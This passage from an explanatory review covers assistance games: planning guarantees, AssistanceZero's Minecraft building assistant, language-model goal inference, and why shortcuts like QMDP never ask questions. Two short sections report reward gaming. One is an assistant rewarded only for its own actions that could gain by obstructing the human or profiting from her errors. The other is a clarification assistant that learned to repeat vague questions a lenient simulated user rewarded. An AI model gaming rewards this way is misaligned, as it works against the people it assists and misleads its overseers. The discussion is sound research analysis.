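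Under this condition, the effect of a wrong starting belief fades exponentially fast as observations come in, so the planner can use only a short window of recent actions and observations. For a fixed γ_obs, the time to find a nearly optimal policy is quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, a function such as n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, which is far smaller than 2ⁿ, at about 10³⁰¹, but still far too many steps to run in practice.

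In the tea example, the human takes out the milk with probability 0.9 for tea and 0.3 for coffee. Certainty of tea and certainty of coffee are beliefs a distance of 2 apart, and the distributions they give over her action are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 apart. So γ_obs is 1.2/2 = 0.6, and her choice about the milk is enough to satisfy the condition, provided she faces such a choice at every step.

Suppose she might also want hot chocolate, in which case she takes out the milk with probability 0.6. An assistant that is sure she wants chocolate expects milk with probability 0.6. So does an assistant that thinks tea and coffee are equally likely, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. These two beliefs are as far apart as possible, but they give the same probabilities for her next action, so γ_obs is zero.

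Golowich and colleagues point out that their condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states. The assistant observes the world state and the human's action, and the hidden state is the world state and the human's goal, θ. The human therefore needs at least as many actions as there are possible goals, whatever the probabilities in the game. A person with 30 independent yes-or-no preferences has more than a billion possible goals, and so would need more than a billion actions.

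A game can fail the test even when the human has only two possible goals. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, the human has one of two shapes in mind, and both start with the same first block. The assistant learns nothing about her goal when she places it, so γ_obs is zero at that step. They also identify games in which a human who chooses her actions to teach can make her goal clear in a single step, but this depends on her strategy as well as the task.

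*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) weakens the condition, requiring only that some method of guessing the hidden state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For tea and coffee, the best such method has ρ = 0.75. With hot chocolate added, the best ρ is still about 0.45, although γ_obs drops to zero. Linear programming can find the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ_obs is NP-hard.

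The algorithm relies on long runs of wrong guesses being unlikely. With ρ = 0.45, the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is about 0.3%. The planner cannot observe which guesses were right, so it tracks the probability that each recent guess was the last correct one. These probabilities and the recent history together give a compact approximation of the belief.

An assistance POMDP with a fixed human model always meets this condition to some degree, because the assistant sees the world state and can guess the goal at random, with probability 1/|Θ| of being right. The exponent of the running time contains 1/ρ, and 1/ρ is at most the number of goals. With few goals, planning is therefore quasipolynomial even if the human's behaviour reveals nothing, and informative behaviour lowers the exponent. With many goals, the bound is useful only if single actions reveal a lot about the goal, but a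 person with four possible actions can't single out one goal among thousands in one step.

Over many steps, though, four actions can distinguish thousands of goals, because θ stays the same. If each drinker decides every morning whether to take out the milk, the hot chocolate drinker does so about 60% of the time, the tea drinker 90% and the coffee drinker 30%. After enough mornings the assistant can tell all three apart. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) use this kind of evidence in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*. Their agent is in one of L MDPs, which is drawn at the start and then fixed, as a hidden goal is. They assume that for every state, action and pair of MDPs, the probability of some event differs by at least δ between the two MDPs. With only tea and coffee, δ is 0.6, and adding hot chocolate lowers it to 0.3.

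The planner works out a full plan for the first W steps, with a separate branch for every possible history. At step W it picks the most likely MDP and acts as if that guess were certain. The probability of a wrong guess is at most

L · exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2),

so W has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of goals. For an error of at most 10%, 18 steps are enough for tea and coffee, and 77 for all three drinks. Chen and colleagues also prove a version in which the MDPs need to differ only over several steps and only while the agent follows some optimal policy. An uninformative first block is then less of an obstacle, as long as later moves make up for it.

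The planning time is roughly (|S||A|)^W. With four assistant actions and 100 states, where each state includes the human's last action, the formula gives about 7 × 10⁴⁶ for tea and coffee. With only two goals, the belief is a single number, and Golowich and colleagues note that a planner can divide its range into small intervals, which is far better in this case. The theorem for separated MDPs is less valuable as an algorithm than as an explanation of why distinguishable goals make planning easier.

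Planning can be hard even when the goals are easy to tell apart. Chen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the best value for every set of separated MDPs in time polynomial in the number of MDPs, states, actions and steps, and in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The two more recent theorems don't quite fit assistance games. An assistant's reward depends on the hidden θ, but Dobson and colleagues let the reward depend only on what the agent observes, and Chen and colleagues use the same known reward function in every MDP. The planning methods probably extend to rewards that depend on θ, because an approximate belief is enough to estimate an expected reward, but the papers don't prove it. Both theorems also require a fixed model of the human, so they don't cover a human who changes her behaviour to suit the assistant's plan.

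The kind of planner Chen and colleagues describe stops learning at step W. If it has settled on coffee by then, it keeps serving coffee no matter how often the human takes out the milk. The guarantee still holds because such errors are too rare to affect the average reward much.

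## Can assistance games be solved when there are too many goals to list?

Nearly every method so far computes something for each possible goal, such as a probability in a belief or an entry in a vector. That works when the possible goals are tea and coffee, but not when they are all the houses a person might build from hundreds of blocks. For such games, researchers replace the list of goals with learned predictions from either a neural network trained on one game or a language model that proposes likely goals in words. The best of these assistants save people work, but nobody has proved how far they fall short of the optimum.

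### Earlier planners that sample goals

In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a helper that watches someone do a chore, such as setting the table, in a simulated apartment. A neural network proposes several goals, and a planner predicts what a person with each goal would do next. The helper drops the goals whose predictions don't match the person's behaviour and draws new ones when none are left.

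The helper then looks for a useful subgoal instead of planning the whole task. A subgoal's value is mainly the chance that the person needs it times the steps the helper would save her, minus the helper's effort. Suppose three quarters of the sampled goals need plates, which would take her ten steps to fetch and the helper four. The expected saving is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 steps. If the helper doesn't know which table she is setting, it can hand her the plates.

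*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) studied an assistant that gives advice and leaves the actions to the human. It plans by tree search, as POMCP does. Each simulation starts by drawing a reward function and a set of biases that might lead her to reject good advice. The search therefore accounts for what the assistant would learn about both from her response. In simulated trip planning and stock management, this assistant earned more reward than one that first learned her reward function and then acted for her.

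### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues studied a far larger set of goals in *AssistanceZero*. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, the human has a house plan that the assistant can't see. The two build together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are usually valid. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal and −1 for each incorrect one.

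The plans come from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft, with separate houses for training and testing. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The assistant can still help early on. For example, once the human has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig out the rest without knowing what the roof will look like.

Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human, which turns the game into an assistance POMDP. They first tried to solve it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that plays many games and increases the probability of actions that led to high rewards. PPO is model-free, meaning it learns what to do without learning to predict what will happen.

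PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, the assistant contributed almost nothing:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
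| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

These figures are averages over 1,000 games with a simulated human and unfamiliar houses. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to a noisy reward. Much of the reward comes from blocks the human places, which the assistant barely influences, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. If a block is right with probability p, placing it earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant is rarely that sure, so it loses points by building in its early games and learns not to place blocks.

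PPO had to learn to predict the house and to act on that prediction at the same time, from this one signal. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) successfully used PPO in a small maze to train an assistant when to remind a simulated user and when to tell her what to do, while a separate algorithm tracked how quickly she forgot. The maze is much simpler than the building game, but the result fits the explanation that PPO struggles when it has to form a belief as well as act on it.

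### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search requires the outcome and reward of each move. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, so the network has to predict them.

The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

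- The policy head gives a probability for each of the assistant's actions.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The reward parameter head predicts the goal. In Minecraft, it gives a probability for each block type in each cell of the finished house.
- The human action head predicts what the human will do next.

To choose an action, the assistant runs a number of simulated futures. Each one goes as follows:

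1. At the current history h, pick the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average return so far and π is the policy head's probability. As in POMCP, N counts visits and c controls exploration.
2. Draw the human's action from the human action head.
3. Work out the next state from the rules of the game, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
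4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a new history. Run the network there, and use the value head's estimate instead of playing to the end.
5. Update the averages along the path.

The policy head's probability steers the search towards promising actions, which matters when there are 20,000 to choose from. In step 3, the search scores the human's action with the goal prediction made after she acts, because her action is evidence about the goal. If she places a door, a door probably belongs there. The assistant's own action provides no new evidence about the goal, so the search scores it with the earlier prediction.

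Training alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network to reduce the loss

L = λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V − G)² − λ₃ log p(θ) + λ₄ KL(p ‖ p_old) − λ₅ log p(a^H),

averaged over the steps of the game, where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The five terms have different jobs:

- The first trains the policy head to choose the actions that the search preferred.
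- The second trains the value head to match G, the discounted reward that actually followed.
- The third penalises the network for giving the true goal a low probability. The assistant never sees the goal during play, but the training program does.
- The fourth keeps the goal prediction p close to p_old, the prediction the network made when it played that step. Without this term, the network tends to overfit to the houses it has seen most recently.
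- The fifth penalises it for giving the human's actual action a low probability.

The weights are λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.01, λ₃ = 3 and λ₅ = 1, while λ₄ rises from 0 to 30 during training. In a smaller test, removing the fourth term cut the assistant's share of the house from 25% to 18%. Removing the network's memory cut the share to about zero, as expected in a game where evidence about the goal builds up over time.

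The search is more important during training than afterwards. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off in the finished assistant and used only the policy head, the assistant still built 27% of the house. So AssistanceZero's lead over PPO doesn't come from extra computation at each move. But AssistanceZero trained for longer, with about 8.2 million steps of play compared with 4.9 million for PPO, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

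### Choosing a simulated human

An assistant trained with a simulated human may be of little use to a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour, using 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions. Some models choose actions to maximise reward, and others imitate the recordings. A third kind, called piKL, runs a tree search for high-reward actions but starts from the imitation model's probabilities, so it plans ahead while staying close to what people tend to do.

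| Model of the human | Error in predicting people's actions (cross-entropy) | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models build too fast and predict people badly. The imitation model predicts people best but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors add up over a long game. The piKL model comes close on both measures. A single setting controls the balance, and when it favoured reward more strongly, piKL built 82% of the house in ten minutes but predicted people less well.

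Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each model and paired each assistant with all the other models. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants, and the reward-maximising models the worst. But piKL's search assumes that the other player will do nothing, so it never picks a move to teach the assistant, and any teaching has to come from habits in the recordings.

### The study with real players

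Sixteen people then tried the AssistanceZero assistant trained with piKL. Each practised building one house once, then built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning, and with an expert human. Nobody told them which assistant they had.

Players rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either side, so the ratings are clearly different despite the small sample. Players also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections: when a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong ones.

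The study is good evidence that the assistant helps people, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat the usual way of training chatbots. The fine-tuned assistant first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict what a human builder would do, and then imitated the expert helper in only nine recorded sessions. A commercial chatbot learns from far more examples. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard for a person to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

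### Which approximations have an error bound?

AssistanceZero departs from the exact solution in three main ways, and none of them has a proven error bound.

The assistant plans for a fixed piKL model of the human, so even a perfect solution of the assistance POMDP is only a best response to that model. No theorem relates the model to a real player.

It also uses a learned belief that treats each cell separately. This reduces 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities to 11,000, ten for each of the 1,100 cells, but it loses the connections between cells. Suppose a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood. The goal prediction gives every block a 50% chance of being stone, and can't express that the blocks will match. The separate probabilities are still enough to score the next action, because the reward is a sum over blocks. When the search simulates the human placing a stone block, it runs the network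 again, and the prediction for the rest of the wall can shift to stone. But the network's predictions aren't guaranteed to change by the amount Bayes' rule requires, so the search may overestimate or underestimate what the assistant will learn.

Finally, AssistanceZero's search uses only 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in testing, about as many as an older graphics card can run in real time. The convergence theorems for POMCP assume an accurate simulator and an unlimited number of simulations. AssistanceZero has neither, since it runs few simulations and relies on its own network to predict the human's actions and the rewards.

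### Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions

The two best PPO assistants in the table received reward only for blocks they placed or broke themselves. This removed the noise that the human's actions added to the reward. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can act instead.

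Suppose ten blocks remain, and the human would place six of them and the assistant four. With the shared reward, the assistant receives 10. It gains nothing by obstructing her and placing all ten itself, because it would still receive at most 10. With the private reward, doing the same raises its total from 4 to 10.

The private reward also lets the assistant gain reward from the human's mistakes. If she places a wrong block and the assistant removes it, the shared reward is −1 + 1 = 0, but the private reward is +1. The assistant would therefore get more private reward with a partner who makes more mistakes, as long as it can fix them.

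The warning is about incentives. The PPO assistants weren't seen acting on them, but they may have been too weak to find such a strategy. Without the change, the PPO assistant either avoided building or kept placing and breaking the same block. With it, the assistant built a larger share of the house, but the number of human actions stayed at 200. A designer who looked only at the assistant's share would have counted the change as an improvement.

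### Assistants built on language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to train chatbots with assistance games. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the goal. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Other researchers have built systems based on similar ideas. Some of these systems leave the language model unchanged and use it to reason about goals during the conversation.

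Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, extend assistance games to goals that change as people talk. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12, and then add that it must be dairy-free. After each exchange, a language model proposes sets of goals and removes those that no longer fit. In one version, it also compares the sets in pairs, and the assistant acts on the sets that win most often.

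A separate test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right goal was on the list, comparing pairs found it every time, while asking a language model directly found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, comparing pairs was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods. Ranking can't recover a goal that isn't on the list, which is the same problem as a prior that gives the true goal zero probability, except that here the prior depends on what the language model suggests.

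In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals. Language models did most of the scoring. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or that it converges.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether an assistant should ask a question or act. A language model writes a few guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answers, updates the scores, and estimates how good the assistant's next action would be. The assistant asks a question when that estimate, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting now. This is the same calculation as in the tea example, with the language model estimating every number.

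Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' household test gives simulated users hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, their assistant satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. An assistant fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The method looks only one question ahead, and they have yet to test it with real users.

Other projects train the language model itself. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) treats the conversation as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goal, and uses reinforcement learning with a simulated user. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant to choose between asking, answering, and giving several answers for different readings of the question. The assistant receives its reward weights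 as input, so it can change its behaviour when they change.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without asking about the user's goal. The assistant learns to increase her empowerment, roughly her ability to bring about whatever she might want. It writes the routine code and stops where she has a real choice to make. Programmers in a user study preferred it to a baseline assistant. Puig and colleagues, however, expect help that ignores the person's goal to be counterproductive in many realistic settings.

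Training with a simulated user can go wrong much as the private reward in Minecraft did. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an assistant that earned reward for reducing its uncertainty. The simulated user answered even vague questions, such as whether there was anything to add, by revealing the next part of its goal. The assistant learned to repeat such questions, which scored well in training but didn't work in harder cases. The remedy was to train with a stricter simulated user.

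In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small language model with different simulated users and tested them with 283 people. Training with a language model that was only told to play a user brought no clear benefit, as people preferred the trained copy to the untrained model 51% of the time. They preferred it 58% of the time when the simulated user had itself been trained on real conversations. Using a larger model as the simulated user helped only when that model had been trained on real conversations. As in Minecraft, human data made the simulated partner more useful.

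Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested how well 14 language models could work out what a simulated user wanted. Each conversation began with a vague request and ended with the model trying to pick the right task from 15 similar ones. On average, the models chose correctly 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computing tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and newer ones may do better.

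With more specific shopping requests, human assistants picked the right product 48% of the time and the best model 37%, though the human figure comes from only 50 sessions and five products. When the models read the human assistants' conversations, their median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could use good answers but weren't asking the questions that produced them. Reinforcement learning raised one small model's score on vague shopping requests from 15% to 24% and cut the share of cases in which it was confidently wrong from 53% to 19%.

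## Do cheaper planning methods still gather information?

An assistant can fail to ask a useful question because it can't come up with one, which was part of the problem with the language models that Dai and colleagues tested. It can also fail because its planning method ignores the value of information, as several popular shortcuts do. Such an assistant may never ask, even when asking takes little effort and the answer would resolve all its uncertainty.

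### Ask, wait or guess

Suppose the human is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The assistant can serve a drink, which ends the game and gives a reward of 1 if the drink is right and −1 if it is wrong. It can ask which drink she wants, which gives a reward of −0.2 and always gets a true answer. Or it can wait, which gives a reward of −0.05 and reveals nothing. There is no discounting and no deadline.

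An exact planner asks first, because asking and then serving the right drink is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while serving a drink at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting before asking is worth 0.75 because it only delays the question.

The QMDP method starts by working out what each action would be worth if the assistant knew the goal θ. It then averages those values using the current belief:

Q(b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(a).

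Here Q_θ(a) is the value of taking action a and then acting perfectly for goal θ. The method needs little computation because the planner only solves one ordinary MDP per goal. But the formula assumes that all uncertainty about θ disappears after the next step, whatever the assistant does. Waiting therefore scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and asking scores 0.8. The assistant waits, learns nothing, and faces the same choice with the same scores, so it waits forever. With a ten-step deadline, it would wait nine times and then guess, for an expected total of −0.45.

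Three other shortcuts lead the assistant to guess immediately:

- Certainty equivalence picks the most likely goal and treats it as the true one. If the assistant is sure that the human wants tea, serving tea scores 1, and there is nothing to ask about.
- One-step greedy choice compares only the immediate rewards, which are 0 on average for serving a drink, −0.05 for waiting and −0.2 for asking.
- Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, draws one goal at random from the belief and acts as if it were true.

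| Method | Score for serving a drink | Score for asking | Score for waiting | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| QMDP | 0 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Falls by 0.05 at every step |
| Certainty equivalence | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One-step greedy choice | 0 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 |

The three guessing methods differ once the assistant has some evidence. If tea has probability 0.75, certainty equivalence and greedy choice serve tea and get an average reward of 0.5. Posterior sampling still serves coffee a quarter of the time, so its average reward is only 0.25. Its randomness is useful in a long series of similar tasks, because the agent tries different options and sees their rewards. An assistant in the original game never sees its reward, so it can learn from a wrong guess only through the human's reaction.

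Hindsight optimisation, another common method, assumes that the planner learns every hidden fact and every future chance event in advance. It finds the best plan for each case and averages the results. If the goal is the only thing the planner doesn't know, the scores are the same as QMDP's, so the assistant waits for ever here too.

### Why the information drops out

If the assistant can't wait, the QMDP method chooses optimally in this game. It gives asking the highest score, so the assistant asks once and earns 0.8. The score is accurate because the method assumes all doubt disappears after one step, and the question does remove it in one step.

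However, the assistant would be asking for the wrong reason. Suppose it could also ask about the weather, with a penalty of 0.1. The QMDP score of that question is 0.9, so the assistant would keep asking about the weather forever. It chooses whichever way of passing the time has the smallest penalty, and it asks about the drink only if no other option has a smaller one.

The reason is that, under Bayes' rule, the beliefs an assistant might hold after an observation, weighted by their probabilities, average out to its current belief. In the tea example, there is a 0.6 probability that the human takes out the milk, in which case the assistant's probability of tea rises to 0.75. There is a 0.4 probability that she leaves it, in which case the probability of tea falls to 0.125. The average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the probability the assistant started with.

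The QMDP method values the future at

U(b) = Σ_θ b(θ) V_θ,

where V_θ is the best total reward for an assistant that knows θ. This is a weighted average, so it changes in a straight line as the belief changes. Averaging U over the possible new beliefs gives back U at the old one:

Σ_z P(z | b, a) U(b′) = U(b).

An observation that resolves the uncertainty therefore contributes the same amount as one that gives no information. The true value function is curved. If the assistant has to serve a drink now, its expected reward is 0 when tea has probability 0.5 and 1 when it knows which drink the person wants. Learning this is worth 1, five times the penalty for asking.

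Certainty equivalence and posterior sampling lose this value in another way, because they plan for a single goal as if it were certain, so no observation about the goal could change the plan. Greedy choice loses it by ignoring the later steps in which an answer would be useful. All these assistants can still update their beliefs and act on what they happen to learn, but their planning doesn't account for the fact that they will know more later, or that their own actions affect how much.

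In control engineering, dual control means choosing actions that both steer a system and reveal its unknown properties. For example, a driver on an icy road may tap the brakes well before a bend, losing a little speed to find out how much grip there is. A passive learner updates its estimate of the grip each time it brakes, but never brakes in order to find out. The optimal assistant in an assistance game is a dual controller whose unknown property is θ.

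### How far ahead must the assistant look?

An assistant can account for the value of information by searching through the beliefs it might hold in the future. Fern and colleagues do this with sparse sampling. For each action, the planner samples a few possible outcomes, updates the belief after each, and repeats this to a fixed depth. It then scores the final beliefs with a fast heuristic such as QMDP.

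A shallow search that uses QMDP to score its final level can still leave the assistant waiting forever. The search subtracts a penalty for each wait within its depth, but it assumes that all uncertainty disappears right after the last level. In the ask-or-wait game, where the penalty is 0.05, waiting scores 0.90 at depth one, 0.85 at depth two, 0.80 at depth three and 0.75 at depth four. Asking scores 0.80 at every depth, so it doesn't beat waiting until depth four. If the penalty were 0.01, the search would need a depth of 20. Running time grows exponentially with depth, so the search needs the most computation to favor asking when the penalty for waiting is smallest.

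Changing the heuristic helps more than searching deeper. Suppose the planner scores each final belief by the value of serving the more likely drink immediately. At depth one, waiting then scores −0.05 and asking scores 0.8, so the assistant asks. But this pessimistic heuristic can fail when the assistant has to do something else before it can ask. If it must first walk to the next room to find the human, with a penalty of 0.05, a depth-one search counts only that penalty, so the assistant guesses. A depth-two search includes asking and serving the right drink, and values the whole plan at 0.75. Each step before the question requires one more level of search.

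Point-based value iteration can also undervalue the question, depending on which beliefs it samples. If the sample contains only the belief that tea and coffee are equally likely, the planner keeps a single plan for the last step, such as "serve tea". It then assigns no value to asking, because the assistant would serve tea whatever the answer. Once the sample also includes certainty of tea and certainty of coffee, the planner keeps both plans and gives the question its full value of 0.8. The method of Pineau and colleagues tends to add these two beliefs because they are far from the one already in the sample.

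POMCP, the tree search of Silver and Veness, still chooses to ask the question if it runs enough simulations. Its early estimates come mostly from random play. If random play serves either drink with equal probability, the estimated value is −0.2 for asking first and 0 for guessing. The estimate for asking rises towards 0.8 only after the search has added both answers to the tree and tried serving each drink after each answer. An assistant that has to act after a few simulations may therefore guess.

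The tree must also branch on what the assistant would observe. Each POMCP simulation draws a goal, but the search chooses the assistant's actions from the history, which is the same for both goals until an observation distinguishes them. A planner that instead solves the game separately for each drawn goal and averages the results is using QMDP. Puig and colleagues' helper is close to this, since it values a subgoal by the average number of steps that subgoal saves across the sampled goals.

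### When the human's behaviour answers the question

Fern and colleagues have a good argument for not worrying about whether approximate planners gather information. A person pursuing a goal usually reveals it through ordinary actions. An assistant that does nothing may soon learn what it needs, so it has little reason to choose actions to gather information. The entropy bound makes this precise for helper-action MDPs. For more general problems, they expect myopic methods to work well whenever the person's early actions reveal the goal.

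The ask-or-wait game can show how quickly is quickly enough. Suppose that each time the assistant waits, the human does something that points to one of the drinks. It points to the right one with a fixed probability, independently each time. The QMDP assistant then stops waiting once one drink has a probability above 0.975. The results are:

| How often her actions point to the right drink | Average number of waits | Expected total with QMDP | Best possible total |
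|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 48 | −1.45 | 0.80 |
| 50% | Never stops | Falls without limit | 0.80 |

At 90%, waiting is the right choice, and an assistant that asked first would waste money. At 80%, QMDP loses a little. At 60%, the assistant does worse than if it had just guessed, even though it eventually serves the right drink about 98% of the time. It spends too much on waiting because QMDP never compares the cost of another wait with what the wait is likely to reveal.

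Fern and colleagues' experiments mostly support their argument. In one game, 12 graduate students moved through a grid of rooms to fetch things while an assistant opened doors for them. The assistant reduced the actions they needed by 51% with a QMDP heuristic and by 55% with a rollout heuristic, which assumes that the assistant helps once and the human then finishes alone. An assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%. The gap arose partly because the human always had to open the first door herself.

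With simulated users, deeper search raised the saving from 54% to 62%. But it increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds, and the results varied so much that their margins overlap. The simulated users followed the same policy that the search sampled from, so the search had a more accurate model than it would have with real people. In a second game, about cooking, a search that took 77 times as long made no significant difference.

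The assistant also waited in practice in the cooking game, where it could fetch, mix or heat ingredients for one of eight recipes, or do nothing. With the QMDP heuristic, it tended to do nothing until one recipe was far more likely than the others, and it saved the students 54% of their actions. With the rollout heuristic, it helped sooner and saved 64%. The rollout heuristic also assigns no value to information, but it does better because it treats waiting as leaving the work to the human, whereas QMDP treats it as a step towards perfect knowledge.

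These games did little to expose the weaknesses of myopic planners. The assistant had no questions to ask, and Fern and colleagues barred it from pouring ingredients because pouring is irreversible. Opening the wrong door left the human no worse off. Information is most valuable when a mistake is serious and permanent, so the games left out the cases where ignoring it would have done the most harm. Fern and colleagues suggest that a small amount of search could handle questions. That is true for some heuristics, but a search that uses QMDP to estimate values at its leaves may have to go much deeper.

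### Averaging over goals or sampling one

When the human's goal is uncertain, QMDP can find an action that helps with several likely goals at once, so it is safer than sampling a single goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) compared the two methods in an assistant that follows ambiguous instructions, such as a request for "the red key" when there are three. The assistant lists the possible goals and works out how the human would like the two of them to achieve each one. It then updates its belief about her goal from her movements and words, using a language model to estimate how likely she would be to phrase a given plan that way.

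The tests used 30 grid puzzles with locked doors, keys and gems, and 25 household tasks such as setting a table. A program played the human. Posterior sampling produced plans that were 9% longer than QMDP's in the grid puzzles and 22% longer in the household tasks. It also increased the burden on the human by 8% and 33%, respectively.

In one puzzle, the human asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. The first leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. The second is quicker for the blue gem, which the assistant thinks is the more likely goal, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. The QMDP assistant opens the first door, while the sampling assistant opens the second 66% of the time because it plans only for the gem it has sampled.

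Sampling did better than QMDP in one grid puzzle, where the human's roundabout behaviour misled the assistant about her goal. The QMDP assistant confidently did the wrong thing, while the sampling assistant was sometimes right by luck. This result is a reason to be wary of a bad belief, but it is only weak support for choosing actions at random.

An assistant can also learn a lot by continuing to watch, though a clear instruction at the start can make much of that watching unnecessary. In the main tests, the assistant stopped updating its belief after the instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then ran a version that kept updating. When the assistant had only the human's movements to go on, the share of its chosen keys and doors that were right rose from 43% to 88% in the grid. When it also had her instruction, it was already right 97% of the time, so further watching could add almost nothing.

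Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier methods also treat the assistant's own actions as evidence of the human's goal, as if those actions followed her plan. If an assistant using such a method has done nothing so far, it may conclude that the human must have a goal for which she needs no help, which gives it a reason to keep waiting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant avoids this by updating only on what the human does and how the world changes.

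But the assistant in these tests couldn't ask questions, and QMDP wouldn't have used them well if it could. In the grid, waiting has a penalty of 0.6 and most other actions have a penalty of 1. If asking a question also had a penalty of 1, QMDP would rate it 0.4 worse than waiting, however informative the answer might be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people ask questions when they are confused, and that an assistant would have to plan over its future beliefs to do the same.

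### Where watching stops being enough

Watching works only if the human acts differently for different goals before the assistant has to commit. If her first move fits every goal, as in the block-building example, the assistant can wait for the next one. But if it has to act now, it must ask or guess.

The human may also be waiting for the assistant. For example, a person might stand next to a heavy box expecting help while the assistant waits for evidence about where to put it, and neither learns anything. Asking aloud would take a few seconds, but QMDP assigns asking no more value than standing still.

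Some preferences rarely show up in what people do. A guest who can't eat nuts behaves like any other guest until someone serves nuts, so the assistant could watch for an hour without finding out. A planner that models its own future belief can predict that it would learn this by asking but not by watching for the next hour.

Learning from behaviour is also harder when people don't yet know what they want. Chan and colleagues point out that most methods for inferring preferences assume the human acts more or less optimally given those preferences, and that this assumption can fail while she is still finding out what she likes. If she tries coffee to see whether she enjoys it, an assistant that treats this as a settled preference will draw the wrong conclusion. Asking her doesn't fully solve the problem, because she may not know the answer. It might be more useful to help her try different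 drinks.

### Learning to ask over several turns

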